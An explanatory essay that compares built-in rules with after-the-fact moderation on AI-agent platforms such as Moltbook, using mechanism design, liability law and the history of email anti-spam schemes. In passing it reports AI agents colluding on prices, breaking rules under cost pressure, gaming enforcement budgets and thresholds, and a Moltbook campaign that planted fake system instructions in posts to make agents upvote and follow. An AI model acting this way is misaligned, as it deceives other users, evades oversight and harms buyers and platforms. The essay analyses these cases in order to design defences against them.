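# Built-in rules versus after-the-fact moderation on platforms for AI agents

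## What an agent-only platform is, and two ways to govern it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as posting or paying, without a person approving each one. An agent-only platform is an online service intended for these agents. People own the agents and may watch, but the agents do the posting, voting and trading. The best-known example is Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026 with the tagline "Humans welcome to observe".

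These platforms have the same problems as online forums, such as spam, rigged votes and fraud, but at machine speed. A platform owner can respond in two ways. One is to build rules into the software, such as a charge for each post, a cap on posts per hour, or a requirement that every account trace back to a known person. The other is moderation, which means letting posts appear, then removing the harmful ones and banning the accounts behind them. It is still unclear whether built-in rules prevent harmful collective behaviour better than moderation does, and much of the evidence comes from older systems such as email and blockchains.

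### How an agent joins Moltbook

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs continuously on the computer of the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) and sends text to a language model, which may run on the same machine or on a company's servers. OpenClaw also relies on plain text files. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes the main ones: SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, MEMORY.md holds a compressed history of what it has done, and HEARTBEAT.md governs what it does when a timer activates it. The agent reloads SOUL.md at every activation and can edit these files itself.

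Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, traced the steps from there to Moltbook. The operator installs a "skill", a text file of instructions for some task, in this case using Moltbook. The agent registers with a single request to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs deal with the site, and a human then confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. The skill also has the agent add an item to its heartbeat checklist: if 30 minutes have passed since the last check, fetch the file heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. (Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, gives the interval as four hours or more. Moltbook changed its instruction files six times in the first 40 days, so the two figures may describe different versions.)

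On a typical visit, the agent reads the feed, may comment on a post or write one of its own, and then stops until the next heartbeat. It can also vote posts up or down, follow other agents and subscribe to topic communities called submolts. Votes determine a post's score and add to its author's "karma". These features closely copy Reddit's, but Reddit has no instruction file. Moltbook's owner can edit that one file on its own server and, within an hour, change what many thousands of agents do, at least where their operators have left the default loop in place. The agents aren't paid to take part. Zerhoudi and colleagues think they post because a language model tends to follow whatever instructions it is given.

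### Size, ownership and other platforms

The fullest count comes from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which covers Moltbook's public record from its creation to October 6, 2026. It reports 4.19 million posts, 19.6 million comments and 33,324 submolts, created by 184,909 agents.

Registered accounts are far more numerous, but they are a much weaker measure of activity. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset built by polling the site continuously, reports over a million registrations within the first week. By mid-April, Moltbook's own counter showed 2.88 million, of which about 204,000 were listed as verified. Registration is free, and most of the 2.88 million accounts never posted.

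Activity also peaked early. About 124,000 agents a week were active during the launch, and De Marzo and colleagues report that this number later fell by more than a factor of ten. In October the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of new active agents. Most of the research on Moltbook covers February and early March 2026, when the site was crowded, new and barely secured, which limits how far the results apply to a settled platform.

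Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, built the first version of Moltbook in a few days with the help of his own agent. Meta, which now owns the platform, announced the purchase on March 10, 2026. Sobhan (2026) reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

Agent-only networks existed before Moltbook. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Hui, 2025) studies Chirper.ai, a Twitter-like site populated entirely by language-model agents, with over 65,000 agents and 7.7 million posts. The newer platforms are mostly small, and they differ in how they keep order. *The Colony vs Moltbook vs Agentchan vs Agent Arena* (Easton, 2026) compares several as of April. It is marketing, and its declared author is an AI agent that promotes The Colony, so its figures deserve some caution. The Colony had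 405 agents, who earn higher posting limits as other members vote for their work. Agentchan is an anonymous message board with no accounts or reputation. Agent Arena is a marketplace with over 22,000 registered agents, and it charges five cents to register and a tenth of a cent per search or review.

1F916, a forum named after the Unicode code point for the robot-face emoji, comes closest to governing by built-in rules alone. Each agent gets one post, 20 comments and 50 votes a day. The software rejects near-duplicates and filters nothing else. An AI agent maintains the code, though a human "landlord" holds the credentials and a veto.

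### How much of Moltbook people wrote

None of these sites can reliably keep humans out. In an August Mastodon post, Rheingold (2026) quoted 1F916's greeting to human visitors: "nothing at the door stops you from posting by hand". Bulletin, another board for agents, checks only a cryptographic signature, so it "cannot tell whether a person or a program holds the key" (Harper, *Bulletin live*).

On Moltbook the problem was worse, because the site had almost no security for its first days. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, found that anyone could get into its database with a key from the site's code. They could then post as any agent and rewrite existing posts. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person posing as one. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Wiz also found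 about 17,000 humans behind 1.5 million agents, and that Nagli could register a million more in minutes. The average of 88 agents per person is misleading, because in the data behind *MoltGraph* (2026), Schlicht's own X account has 2,328 linked agents, kept for maintenance and testing, and no other account has more than four. Mass registration probably produced many accounts that no one used afterward.

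People can influence an agent's posts without writing them. 10a Labs (2026) points out in *When Agents Talk* that operators write the configuration files, and so decide what beliefs an agent professes, what topics it discusses and what tone it uses.

Li tried to measure direct prompting by how regularly agents post. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it by hand will break the pattern. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li classes as human-influenced. Li also traced six of the most famous episodes, including the invented religion and the manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with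 a clearly autonomous agent.

The percentages are less certain than they look. Li acknowledges that an agent may post irregularly because of its configured personality or a faulty host. Li also found no association between an author's timing and either the promotional wording of its posts or the profile of its owner. The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents with irregular timing came back first. But every agent needed its owner to log it in again, so these agents may have returned first only because their owners were paying more attention.

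The test can also fail in the other direction. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study whose Moltbook agents woke every 20 minutes and had a fixed seven-step script for each session. Agents run this way could post with perfect regularity and pass as autonomous, even though people had laid down nearly everything they did. Timing is evidence of how an agent is scheduled, but only weak evidence of who decides what it posts.

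There is decent evidence on the other side. Lewis identified three agents whose sub-second timestamps show machine signatures that rule out a human controlling them. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* reports that its writer had his own copy of Claude join in, and that its comments were much like the others. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that many of the most popular X posts about the site were fakes, but took the volume of material on Moltbook as a sign that bots had written much of it. It is most likely that language models produced most of the text, people set much of its direction, and the posts that made the site famous are the least trustworthy part of the record.

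Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a crowd of agents with little autonomy forms a society of their operators. Their example is algorithmic trading, where programs interact at great scale but follow strategies that belong to the firms. If Moltbook is like that, then a herd or a feud on the site is evidence about the operators, and a penalty can work only if an operator loses something by it. If the agents do decide for themselves, the text they read matters more. Moltbook seems to be a mixture of the two. 10a Labs notes that agents keep posting and responding to one another after their operators have stopped watching them, and that the outcome may be outside any single person's control.

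### The harms and the two remedies

Collective harm is harm that many agents cause together, though each act alone may be trivial. Three kinds appear repeatedly in research on agents.

Flooding is the simplest. 10a Labs found that at 16:06 UTC on January 31, 2026, Moltbook received 4,999 nearly identical posts within one minute, under the slogan "Karma for Karma". Any one of them was a minor nuisance. Together they came to more than a tenth of a normal day's posts at that time. (They came from a pair of accounts that probably had a single operator, so the crowd was counterfeit, but the harm still lay in the total.)

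The same accounts also tried vote rigging, in which coordinated or coerced votes replace honest ones. A second campaign of 1,884 posts contained fake commands to upvote and follow, disguised as hidden system instructions. An agent that mistook these for real instructions would vote as the posters wanted. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed.

Collusion is harder to see because it needs no spam or deception. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents, assigned to compete in a market, divided it among themselves without being told to. Each agent's choices looked like ordinary business, but buyers lost out because the sellers no longer competed.

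The case for preventing such harms by rule draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that participants pursuing their own aims produce the outcome the designer wants. A standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid never sets the price, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, and the seller doesn't have to rely on their honesty.

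A built-in rule is one that the platform's owner sets in advance and the software applies to every act, without anyone judging the particular case. The daily quotas on 1F916 are an example. Such a rule works well only if its designer foresees how users will respond to it. A quota per account, for instance, achieves little if one operator can open a thousand accounts.

After-the-fact moderation means judging content or accounts once they have appeared, then removing, demoting or banning them. Lewis describes a case from Wikipedia, a human platform, where an agent called Tom wrote articles. Editors noticed Tom and asked it who was behind it, and Tom was then blocked from editing.

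### Borderline cases

The two definitions differ in when a measure acts and in whether someone or something has to judge content. Measures that act before a post appears usually don't require judging its content, and those that act afterward usually do, though there are exceptions. For example, a rate limit (a cap on how many actions an account may take in a given time) stops a post before anyone sees it and requires only a count. A ban for posting malware comes after the post and requires deciding whether the post contained malware.

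| Measure | When it acts | What it requires | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Before the post appears | A count | Built-in rule |
| Content filter at submission | Before the post appears | Usually a judgment of meaning | Moderation, moved earlier |
| Deposit lost after a proved violation | After the act | A proof that software can check | Built-in rule |
| Ban | After the act | Usually a judgment of conduct | Moderation |
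| Instruction asking agents not to post | Before the act | The agent's compliance | Neither |

Content filters are the case most likely to mislead because, like rate limits, they are automatic and act early. A filter that blocks exact copies of a known password format does work like a rate limit, but one that blocks "manipulative" posts has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. When 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts, the model flagged 41,793 as harmful. Of those, 29,449 fell into the manipulative category, where human reviewers most often disagreed with the model. Running the same classifier before publication would not resolve that disagreement.

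The lost deposit is the reverse case. The penalty comes after the harm, sometimes long after. But if a program can verify the violation, such as one key having signed two contradictory statements, no one has to judge the case, and the operator knows the penalty before acting. If a jury instead votes on whether a post was abusive, the same lost deposit becomes a fine imposed by moderators.

Whether a ban counts as a built-in rule or as moderation depends on what triggers it. Software that suspends any account after five attempts to exceed its quota is applying a built-in rule. Most bans, however, depend on someone's interpretation of what the account did, so the table puts them under moderation.

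Timing determines whether other agents act on a harmful post before the platform does. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median wait for a first comment on Moltbook was 55 seconds, so a moderator who takes ten minutes will usually act after other agents have responded. Judgment instead affects how much effort each decision takes, how often it is wrong, and whether anyone can dispute it.

An instruction asking agents not to post requires no judgment and applies before anything is posted, but it is not a rule in the sense used here, because the server would still accept the post. It has more force on Moltbook than a guideline has on a human forum, because agents fetch the owner's text and carry it out. That force depends on where the instruction appears, since agents there ignored general advice until it became an explicit step in the checklist. An operator who doesn't like the step can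 also remove it by editing the agent's own files.

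## The argument for building rules in, premise by premise

The case for built-in rules rests on four premises:

1. Agents act too quickly and cheaply for review after the fact to keep up.
2. Agents, or the operators behind them, respond to costs and constraints.
3. The designer can specify the harm in advance, or put a price on it without reading the content.
4. Honest participants lose less from the rule than the harm it avoids.

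All four have to hold for the same harm. They may hold for spam, for instance, and fail for fraud.

### Speed and the cost of review

Over eleven days on Moltbook, an agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments. Lewis found that 48% of the gaps between them were under five seconds, and 19% were under one second. The agent mostly discussed how agents could trust one another and wasn't a spammer, but a person who spent 30 seconds on each comment would need about 52 hours to check them all. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 spam-flooded posts, which were only 0.8% of all posts but carried about 10 million comments, half of all those stored. At the same rate, checking those comments would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

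But platforms would give this job to software, not people. De Marzo and colleagues used two simple tests to find the flooded threads, counting a thread if fewer than half its comments were unique or if it had fewer than one distinct author for every five comments. A language model can also review a post in a few seconds, usually before other agents have commented on it. Even strong advocates of built-in rules accept that oversight would need to be automated. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to interact too often for human overseers to follow, and suggest that weaker AI systems might help supervise stronger ones.

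So the premise is true of human moderators but not of AI ones, at least on speed. The remaining argument is about cost and reliability. A spammer who pastes the same text 5,000 times pays almost nothing per copy, while using a model to review posts costs money for every post, including the honest ones. Software can catch exact copies cheaply, though, and a spammer who has a model reword each copy pays for computation too, so the gap isn't always large. Reliability may matter more, because an attacker can put instructions in the text that an AI reviewer has to read. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI judges need protection against this. A posting quota only counts posts, so instructions inside them don't affect it.

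*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a middle way, in which a responsible person decides in advance how an agent's rules apply to whole classes of acts. Software then applies those decisions within milliseconds and sends the person only the cases the rules can't settle. This saves time only if there are few such cases.

### Whether agents respond

A rule can either block an act or penalize it. Only blocking works whatever the agent wants, because a penalty works only if someone cares about it.

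*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares built-in rules with after-the-fact moderation in a simulated town. The town's ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. When the software blocked those four acts, there were no crimes in five runs. With no enforcement, there were 191. In two further conditions, the software allowed crimes, but a victim or witness could report them, and a proven report brought an automatic sanction. Those conditions had more crimes than the one with no enforcement, at 267 and 260.

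The zero is guaranteed, because a refused command has no effect. The higher totals under sanctions come from a single agent, Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". Excluding Anchor, crimes fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 and 9 with it. In a follow-up that made reporting easier, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and a sanctioned agent typically offended again one turn (one game hour) later. Sanctions may therefore have restrained the agents that rarely offended, but they did not restrain Anchor, which offended constantly. This is a small study of one model, and its researchers designed the enforcement system they were testing.

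Other models respond differently. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, against $2,800 for an uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time when the prompt simply stated the requirement. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time, and with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine it went back to 100%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed every time with or without the small fine. (Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little.)

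This is a warning for anyone setting a posting charge, because a model that would have obeyed a plain prohibition may treat a small fine as a price worth paying. Parents at some Israeli daycare centres similarly collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for it. By contrast, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that a peer company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92% when the small fine was in place and the rule was worded as a statement of fact.

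*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) also found that agents broke rules under economic pressure, while matched controls never did. And agents can respond to penalties nobody designed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research finding that pricing agents avoid price cuts partly because they expect rivals to retaliate.

It may matter little whether the agent itself responds to penalties, as long as its operator does. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests, a board policy that put cost first cut compliance to between 0% and 4% in five of the models, whatever the fine. An agent told to flood a site may keep doing so however many penalties it receives, but an operator who has to pay for them can switch it off. This version of the premise is stronger, but it requires the penalty to reach the operator and the operator to notice it.

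### The deterrence condition and the price of a new identity

For an operator who does weigh costs, the standard economic account of deterrence gives a simple condition. The operator acts when

b > k + p·F

where b is the gain from the act, k is the cost of acting, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. A posting charge raises k. Moderation raises p·F, and if it removes the post quickly it also lowers b, because fewer agents see it.

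In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation, for example, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even when every report led to a sanction, the expected penalty was about 0.33 × 210, or 69 points, which was less than the gain. The expected penalty would have exceeded the gain only if the chance of a sanction had been above 80/210, or 38%.

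*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the usual remedy for a low chance of being caught. If a party that causes harm h pays only with probability q, the damages should be h/q, so that the expected payment is still h. A polluter whom the courts catch one time in four should pay four times the harm.

This remedy fails when the offender can walk away from the penalty. Suppose a new identity costs R. A penalised operator can accept F or abandon the account and pay R, and will choose whichever is cheaper. The effective penalty is therefore at most the smaller of F and R, and the condition becomes

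b > k + p·min(F, R)

If R is ten cents, a $1,000 fine on the account is really a ten-cent fine. Better detection doesn't help much either, because even an operator who is certain to be caught loses only ten cents.

R covers everything the operator has to spend or give up to get back to the same position, including registration fees, a deposit that the platform keeps, and the time it takes to earn back posting limits or reputation. R doesn't cap penalties against the operator personally, such as a lawsuit, but those require someone to know who the operator is.

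*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that research on deterrence has found that people respond more to a high chance of being caught than to a harsh penalty. The formula doesn't reflect this difference, because it treats the chance and the size of a penalty as interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect.

### A flood, with numbers

As an invented example of how the terms interact, suppose an operator wants to send 5,000 spam posts from one account. Each post earns 0.2 cents on average, so together they earn $10, and sending them all costs 50 cents. Moderators catch and ban the account 90% of the time, but only after the posts have earned that money. The operator values the account at $20.

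If the operator couldn't replace the account, moderation alone would be enough, because the expected cost would be $0.50 + 0.9 × $20, or $18.50, well over $10. The table shows what happens when the operator can replace it.

| Arrangement | Expected cost to the operator | Expected profit | Does the flood go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation alone, new account costs 10 cents | $0.59 | $9.41 | Yes |
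| Moderation alone, new account costs $6 | $5.90 | $4.10 | Yes |
| Charge of 0.1 cent per post, no moderation | $5.50 | $4.50 | Yes |
| Charge of 0.2 cents per post, no moderation | $10.50 | –$0.50 | No |
| Charge of 0.1 cent, moderation, new account costs 10 cents | $5.59 | $4.41 | Yes |
| Charge of 0.1 cent, moderation, new account costs $6 | $10.90 | –$0.90 | No |

A large enough charge stops the flood by itself. A charge half that size works only if it is combined with moderation and a new account costs at least $5. When accounts are nearly free, adding moderation to the charge achieves almost nothing.

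The table understates the effect of moderation in one respect, because it assumes a single ban at the end. A moderator who catches every account after 50 posts forces the operator to use 100 accounts. At ten cents each, the accounts cost $10, and once the cost of sending is added, the flood loses money. Fast moderation can therefore make even cheap accounts expensive in total, so the argument again depends on whether moderators can keep up.

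The charge discourages acts that earn too little per post to cover it, and these aren't always the most harmful ones. The Moltbook posts listed in *When Agents Talk* include malware that enrolled its victims in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and stole the keys to their paid services. An attacker needs only one such post to succeed. A fee of 0.2 cents wouldn't deter that attacker, and a fee high enough to do so would drive nearly everyone else away.

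### Specifying the harm in advance

Flooding is the best case for this premise, because a count is enough to detect it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say the important distinction is between meanings that a program can always decide and meanings that it can't. A program can always decide which command an agent used and how many times the agent has used it before, but not whether a message misleads its readers.

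A price can work without a definition of abuse. Economists call a cost that an act imposes on others an externality, and a charge equal to that cost a Pigouvian tax. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a database that many agents search. An agent that adds redundant material makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The software would therefore compare each new entry with the existing ones, and charge a high fee for one that is 95% redundant and a low fee for one that is new and verifiable. The researchers also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions, to discourage what they call "agentic spam".

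The interaction tax doesn't depend on content, but the database fee partly does, because someone has to choose how to measure similarity and decide which existing entries count as verified. Redundancy can also be useful. If ten agents independently report that a piece of software is unsafe, the tenth report adds confidence, but under the fee it would count as clutter. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that the scheme would need a separate way of estimating value for each problem.

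The broader objection is that no designer can list everything that might go wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which products, customers or methods are acceptable, so the agent has to use discretion. More capable agents are also better at reaching measurable goals that leave out part of what people wanted. A platform's rules have the same gap. If they count posts, an operator who wants attention will look for a way to get it that isn't counted.

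This happened on a small scale in the simulated town. In one run, the software set a fixed budget for each type of crime. Once the agents had used up the budget for intimidation, they turned to punching. The software enforced every budget as written, but this redirected some of the aggression instead of stopping it. The agents could also have insulted, deceived or ganged up on one another using only permitted commands. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how often they did.

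So the premise holds for harms that consist of too much of something, and for acts that nobody has a good reason to commit. It is much weaker for deception, and for collusion in which each act is normal on its own.

### What honest participants lose

A flood of posts can cost other people far more than it earns the spammer. Suppose 100 agents read each of the 5,000 posts in the example, and each reading costs the agent's operator a hundredth of a cent in computation. The operators together lose $50, while the spammer gains $10. A rule that prevents the flood is worth having if it costs honest participants less than $50.

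Charging honest agents causes a loss made up of the useful posts that no one writes because of the charge, plus the expense and trouble of making the payments. Counting the fees themselves would overstate this loss. If honest agents write 40,000 posts a day, a charge of 0.2 cents per post collects $80 from them, but the platform can spend that money on the service or return it. On a site like Moltbook, where posting earns nothing, the loss could still be large, because an operator may disconnect an agent rather than set up a payment account for it, even if the bill would be a few cents a month.

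Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more, but admit that costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

There is little evidence for this premise, and it has the least direct support of the four. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed four of the town's 39 tools, chosen because using them was a crime, and did not measure what honest agents lost. They cite results for CaMeL, a system that limits what an agent may do with untrusted data. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of a set of test tasks, compared with 84% with no defence, and a stricter policy reduced this to 67%. These results are for single agents doing office-type tasks, and the losses on a social platform could be larger or smaller.

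### Shavell's comparison of rules and liability

The choice between acting in advance and acting afterwards is an old one in law. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell compared safety regulation with liability, under which people who cause harm must pay for it, and identified four factors that determine which is better. These factors apply fairly well to moderation, though it is a weak form of liability because removing a post does little to penalize its author and a ban rarely reflects the amount of harm done.

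**Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage when private parties understand the risks better than the authority does, because they can choose their own precautions. On an agent platform, who knows more depends on the harm. The owner can see the total volume of posts, which no single operator can, and so is better placed to set a quota. However, the owner may know nothing about a new kind of scam until victims complain. Liability makes use of what victims know, but here the victims are agents, and their operators often aren't watching. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook hardly ever used downvotes, and saw no sign of them enforcing community norms. In the simulated town, agents reported only about a third of crimes, even when they could report them from anywhere.

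**Ability to pay.** Someone who can't pay for the harm they cause has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call such a person "judgment-proof". An agent with a free account is close to the extreme case, since it has only the account to lose. In the 2008 article Shavell lists several remedies, including a minimum level of assets for taking part and liability for whoever has some control over the offender. On a platform, a deposit serves as the minimum level of assets, and tying each agent to its owner makes it possible to hold the owner liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds insurance, which has to be compulsory because people who can't be made to pay have no reason to buy it. This factor clearly favours rules set in advance.

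**The chance of escaping.** Liability also fails when victims don't sue, either because they can't identify the offender or because each has lost too little to bother. Both are likely among agents, so this factor also favours rules. In the example above, 100 readers lost half a dollar each, and none of them would spend an hour trying to recover it. If the harm comes from thousands of agents acting together, there may be no single offender to sue.

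**Administrative cost.** Liability has traditionally had the advantage here, because it costs money only when harm occurs, while regulation costs money all the time. Liability can still be expensive to use. Shavell reports estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that victims receive. Software changes the comparison, because checking a post against a quota costs almost nothing. But processing a fee of a fraction of a cent may cost more than the fee itself.

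All four factors therefore favour a built-in rule against flooding. For deception, the first factor favours penalties afterwards, but the second and third show why those penalties may fail, so neither approach looks adequate alone. Shavell (1983) similarly found, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, that regulation falls short because regulators don't know enough, and liability because offenders may escape suit or be unable to pay. He concluded that using both is generally best.

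Ramakrishnan (2026) is more critical of liability for companies that develop frontier AI, calling liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", partly because society depends on those companies to discover the risks. That reason applies less strongly to agent platforms, because a platform's owner can observe much of what happens on it.

### Two proposals for governing groups of agents

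Two recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents in general. Both start from the view that training each model to behave well isn't enough, because well-behaved agents can still produce bad results together.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are concerned with what they call the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which holds that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of more limited agents that pass tasks to one another, not in a single system. Most safety methods would miss an AGI of this kind because they test one model at a time. The researchers propose four layers of defence: market design, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation.

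The proposal puts market design first, in contrast to approaches that focus only on individual agents or on "post hoc oversight". Besides the charges already described, each agent, and any agent it helped create, would need a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner before entering the market. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to a sudden surge in activity by raising prices or slowing particular agents and, if necessary, pausing all nonessential activity. An agent would have to deposit a stake before taking on a high-stakes task.

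This still relies on judging particular cases, as moderation does. The agent loses its stake if "an independent AI overseer" finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. AI judges would also assess complicated work, which simple software contracts can't do. Tomašev and colleagues say that preventive measures alone are insufficient. Their paper reports no experiments, and they describe many of the measures as still undeveloped.

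Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) present their framework in *Institutional AI* as an answer to that paper. They want to ask "Which environments make compliant policies the best response across contexts" rather than how to train a model to comply. In their framework, an agent's payoff from a set of actions is u(a), and the institution subtracts a sanction S(a) whenever the agent departs from the prescribed behaviour. If the sanction is larger than the most that any agent could gain by departing, no agent can profit by departing alone.

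Pierucci and colleagues would put this into practice with a "governance graph", a public map of the standings an agent can have and what moves it between them. In a simple version, an agent is active, warned, fined or suspended. A public, machine-readable "manifest" sets out the rules, an "Oracle" checks the agents' recorded actions for violations, and a "Controller" applies the sanctions. Agents can also earn back full standing. They rely on formal sanctions alone because AI systems may lack the moral commitments and concern for reputation that help people follow rules.

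They also argue that this approach scales better. Checking how every pair of agents might interact takes about N²/2 checks for N agents, or 499,500 for a thousand of them. The graph needs checking only once, after which the platform just has to track each agent's standing. But this assumes that the Oracle can recognise a violation from one agent's public record. If two agents collude and each one's record looks innocent, something still has to compare the records.

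The proof about sanctions has a similar gap, since it ignores the possibility that an agent will escape detection or start again under a new name. Once these are included, the sanction has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection, but it can't exceed the cost of a new identity. If that cost is low, no sanction is large enough. The framework therefore depends on solving the identity problem, which Tomašev and colleagues make a condition of entry. It also assumes that agents respond to payoffs, but Anchor did not. Pierucci and colleagues have tested their approach in a companion experiment on simulated markets.

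The two proposals differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want every rule and consequence to be public, so that agents can see they are better off complying. Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds to be hidden and changeable, because they expect capable agents to stay just below any threshold they know about, for example by spacing out transactions to avoid triggering a circuit breaker. A platform could probably do both, much as tax authorities do, by publishing its rules and penalties but not exactly how it detects violations.

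Both also depend on whoever runs the system. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central infrastructure and use its safeguards to do harm. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a version of this by dividing ten agents among three organisations and letting one organisation run the platform. There were no crimes when the host was honest, but its own agents committed 71 when it exempted them and deleted their offences from the log. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents and all 55 of its own false accusations. The same tricks failed when each organisation checked every action for itself. A single owner runs Moltbook's server, so the platform's built-in rules protect operators only as far as that owner applies them honestly.

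## Posting costs: what email spam taught about charging senders

Email spam is a standard example of an externality. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. So for each dollar that spam earned, it cost other people about $100. (The true ratio is probably higher, because the costs are for one country and the revenue is for the whole world.)

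Computer scientists and economists worked for years on stopping spam by charging senders a small amount per email, but the idea was never widely adopted. It seems as if such a charge should work, because spammers earn so little per message that a fraction of a cent would wipe out their profit, and most honest senders would hardly notice it. The reasons it wasn't adopted matter for anyone who wants to charge agents for posting.

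### Puzzles instead of postage

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring computing time from senders instead of money, so that a note between friends wouldn't cost as much as a stamp. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message. This might take ten seconds, while the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. Ten seconds would hardly matter to someone sending one letter, but a million messages would take one machine 116 days.

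The scheme works as follows:

1. The sender's program takes the message m, the time t and the recipient's address d, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Call the result x.
2. It computes y = f(x), where f is a function that is slow to compute but quick to check.
3. It sends y along with the message and the time.
4. The recipient's program works out x for itself and checks y against it. If y is wrong or the time is too old, it discards the message.

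Because x depends on the address, a spammer can't reuse one answer for a second recipient. Computing f for many messages also has to take as much work per message as computing it for one. In the simplest version, y is a square root of x modulo a large prime p, so y² and x leave the same remainder when divided by p. Checking this takes one multiplication, while finding y takes at least about log p, or roughly a thousand for a 1,024-bit prime.

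Dwork and Naor let recipients keep a list of frequent correspondents who didn't have to solve a puzzle. Approved bulk mailers could instead pay a fee to an authority that held a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles.

*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler scheme, first proposed in 1997, that needs no authority. The sender's program combines the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number into a string, and hashes it. If the hash begins with at least w zero bits, the string is a valid token. If not, the program changes the number and tries again. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^w, so a token takes 2^w tries on average, or about a million when w is 20. The recipient needs only one hash to check it. The receiving server records used tokens so that nobody can use one twice, and deletes them once they expire.

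Back saw that an attacker could spend a year computing tokens that were all valid on the same day. Adding an unpredictable public value to the puzzle, such as that week's lottery numbers, would limit this. Hijacked machines turned out to be the harder problem. Back also noted that someone who controls many of them can have each one behave like an ordinary user.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

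Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how difficult the work would need to be, first for spammers who buy their own machines and then for those who steal other people's.

A suitable PC cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect. Laurie and Clayton added another $1 a day for the spammer's own earnings, so each machine had to bring in $2 a day. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, that meant sending 40,000 messages a day. But if puzzles made spam scarce, its price would rise, and spammers had charged as much as 0.1 cents in the past. At that price, 2,000 messages a day would be enough. Each puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds to hold a machine to 2,000 messages in the 86,400 seconds of a day.

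Advertisers would probably have paid 0.1 cents per message. About 0.003% of spam messages led to a sale, so at that price each sale would cost the advertiser about $33 in messages, less than the $50 that a mortgage lead alone was worth.

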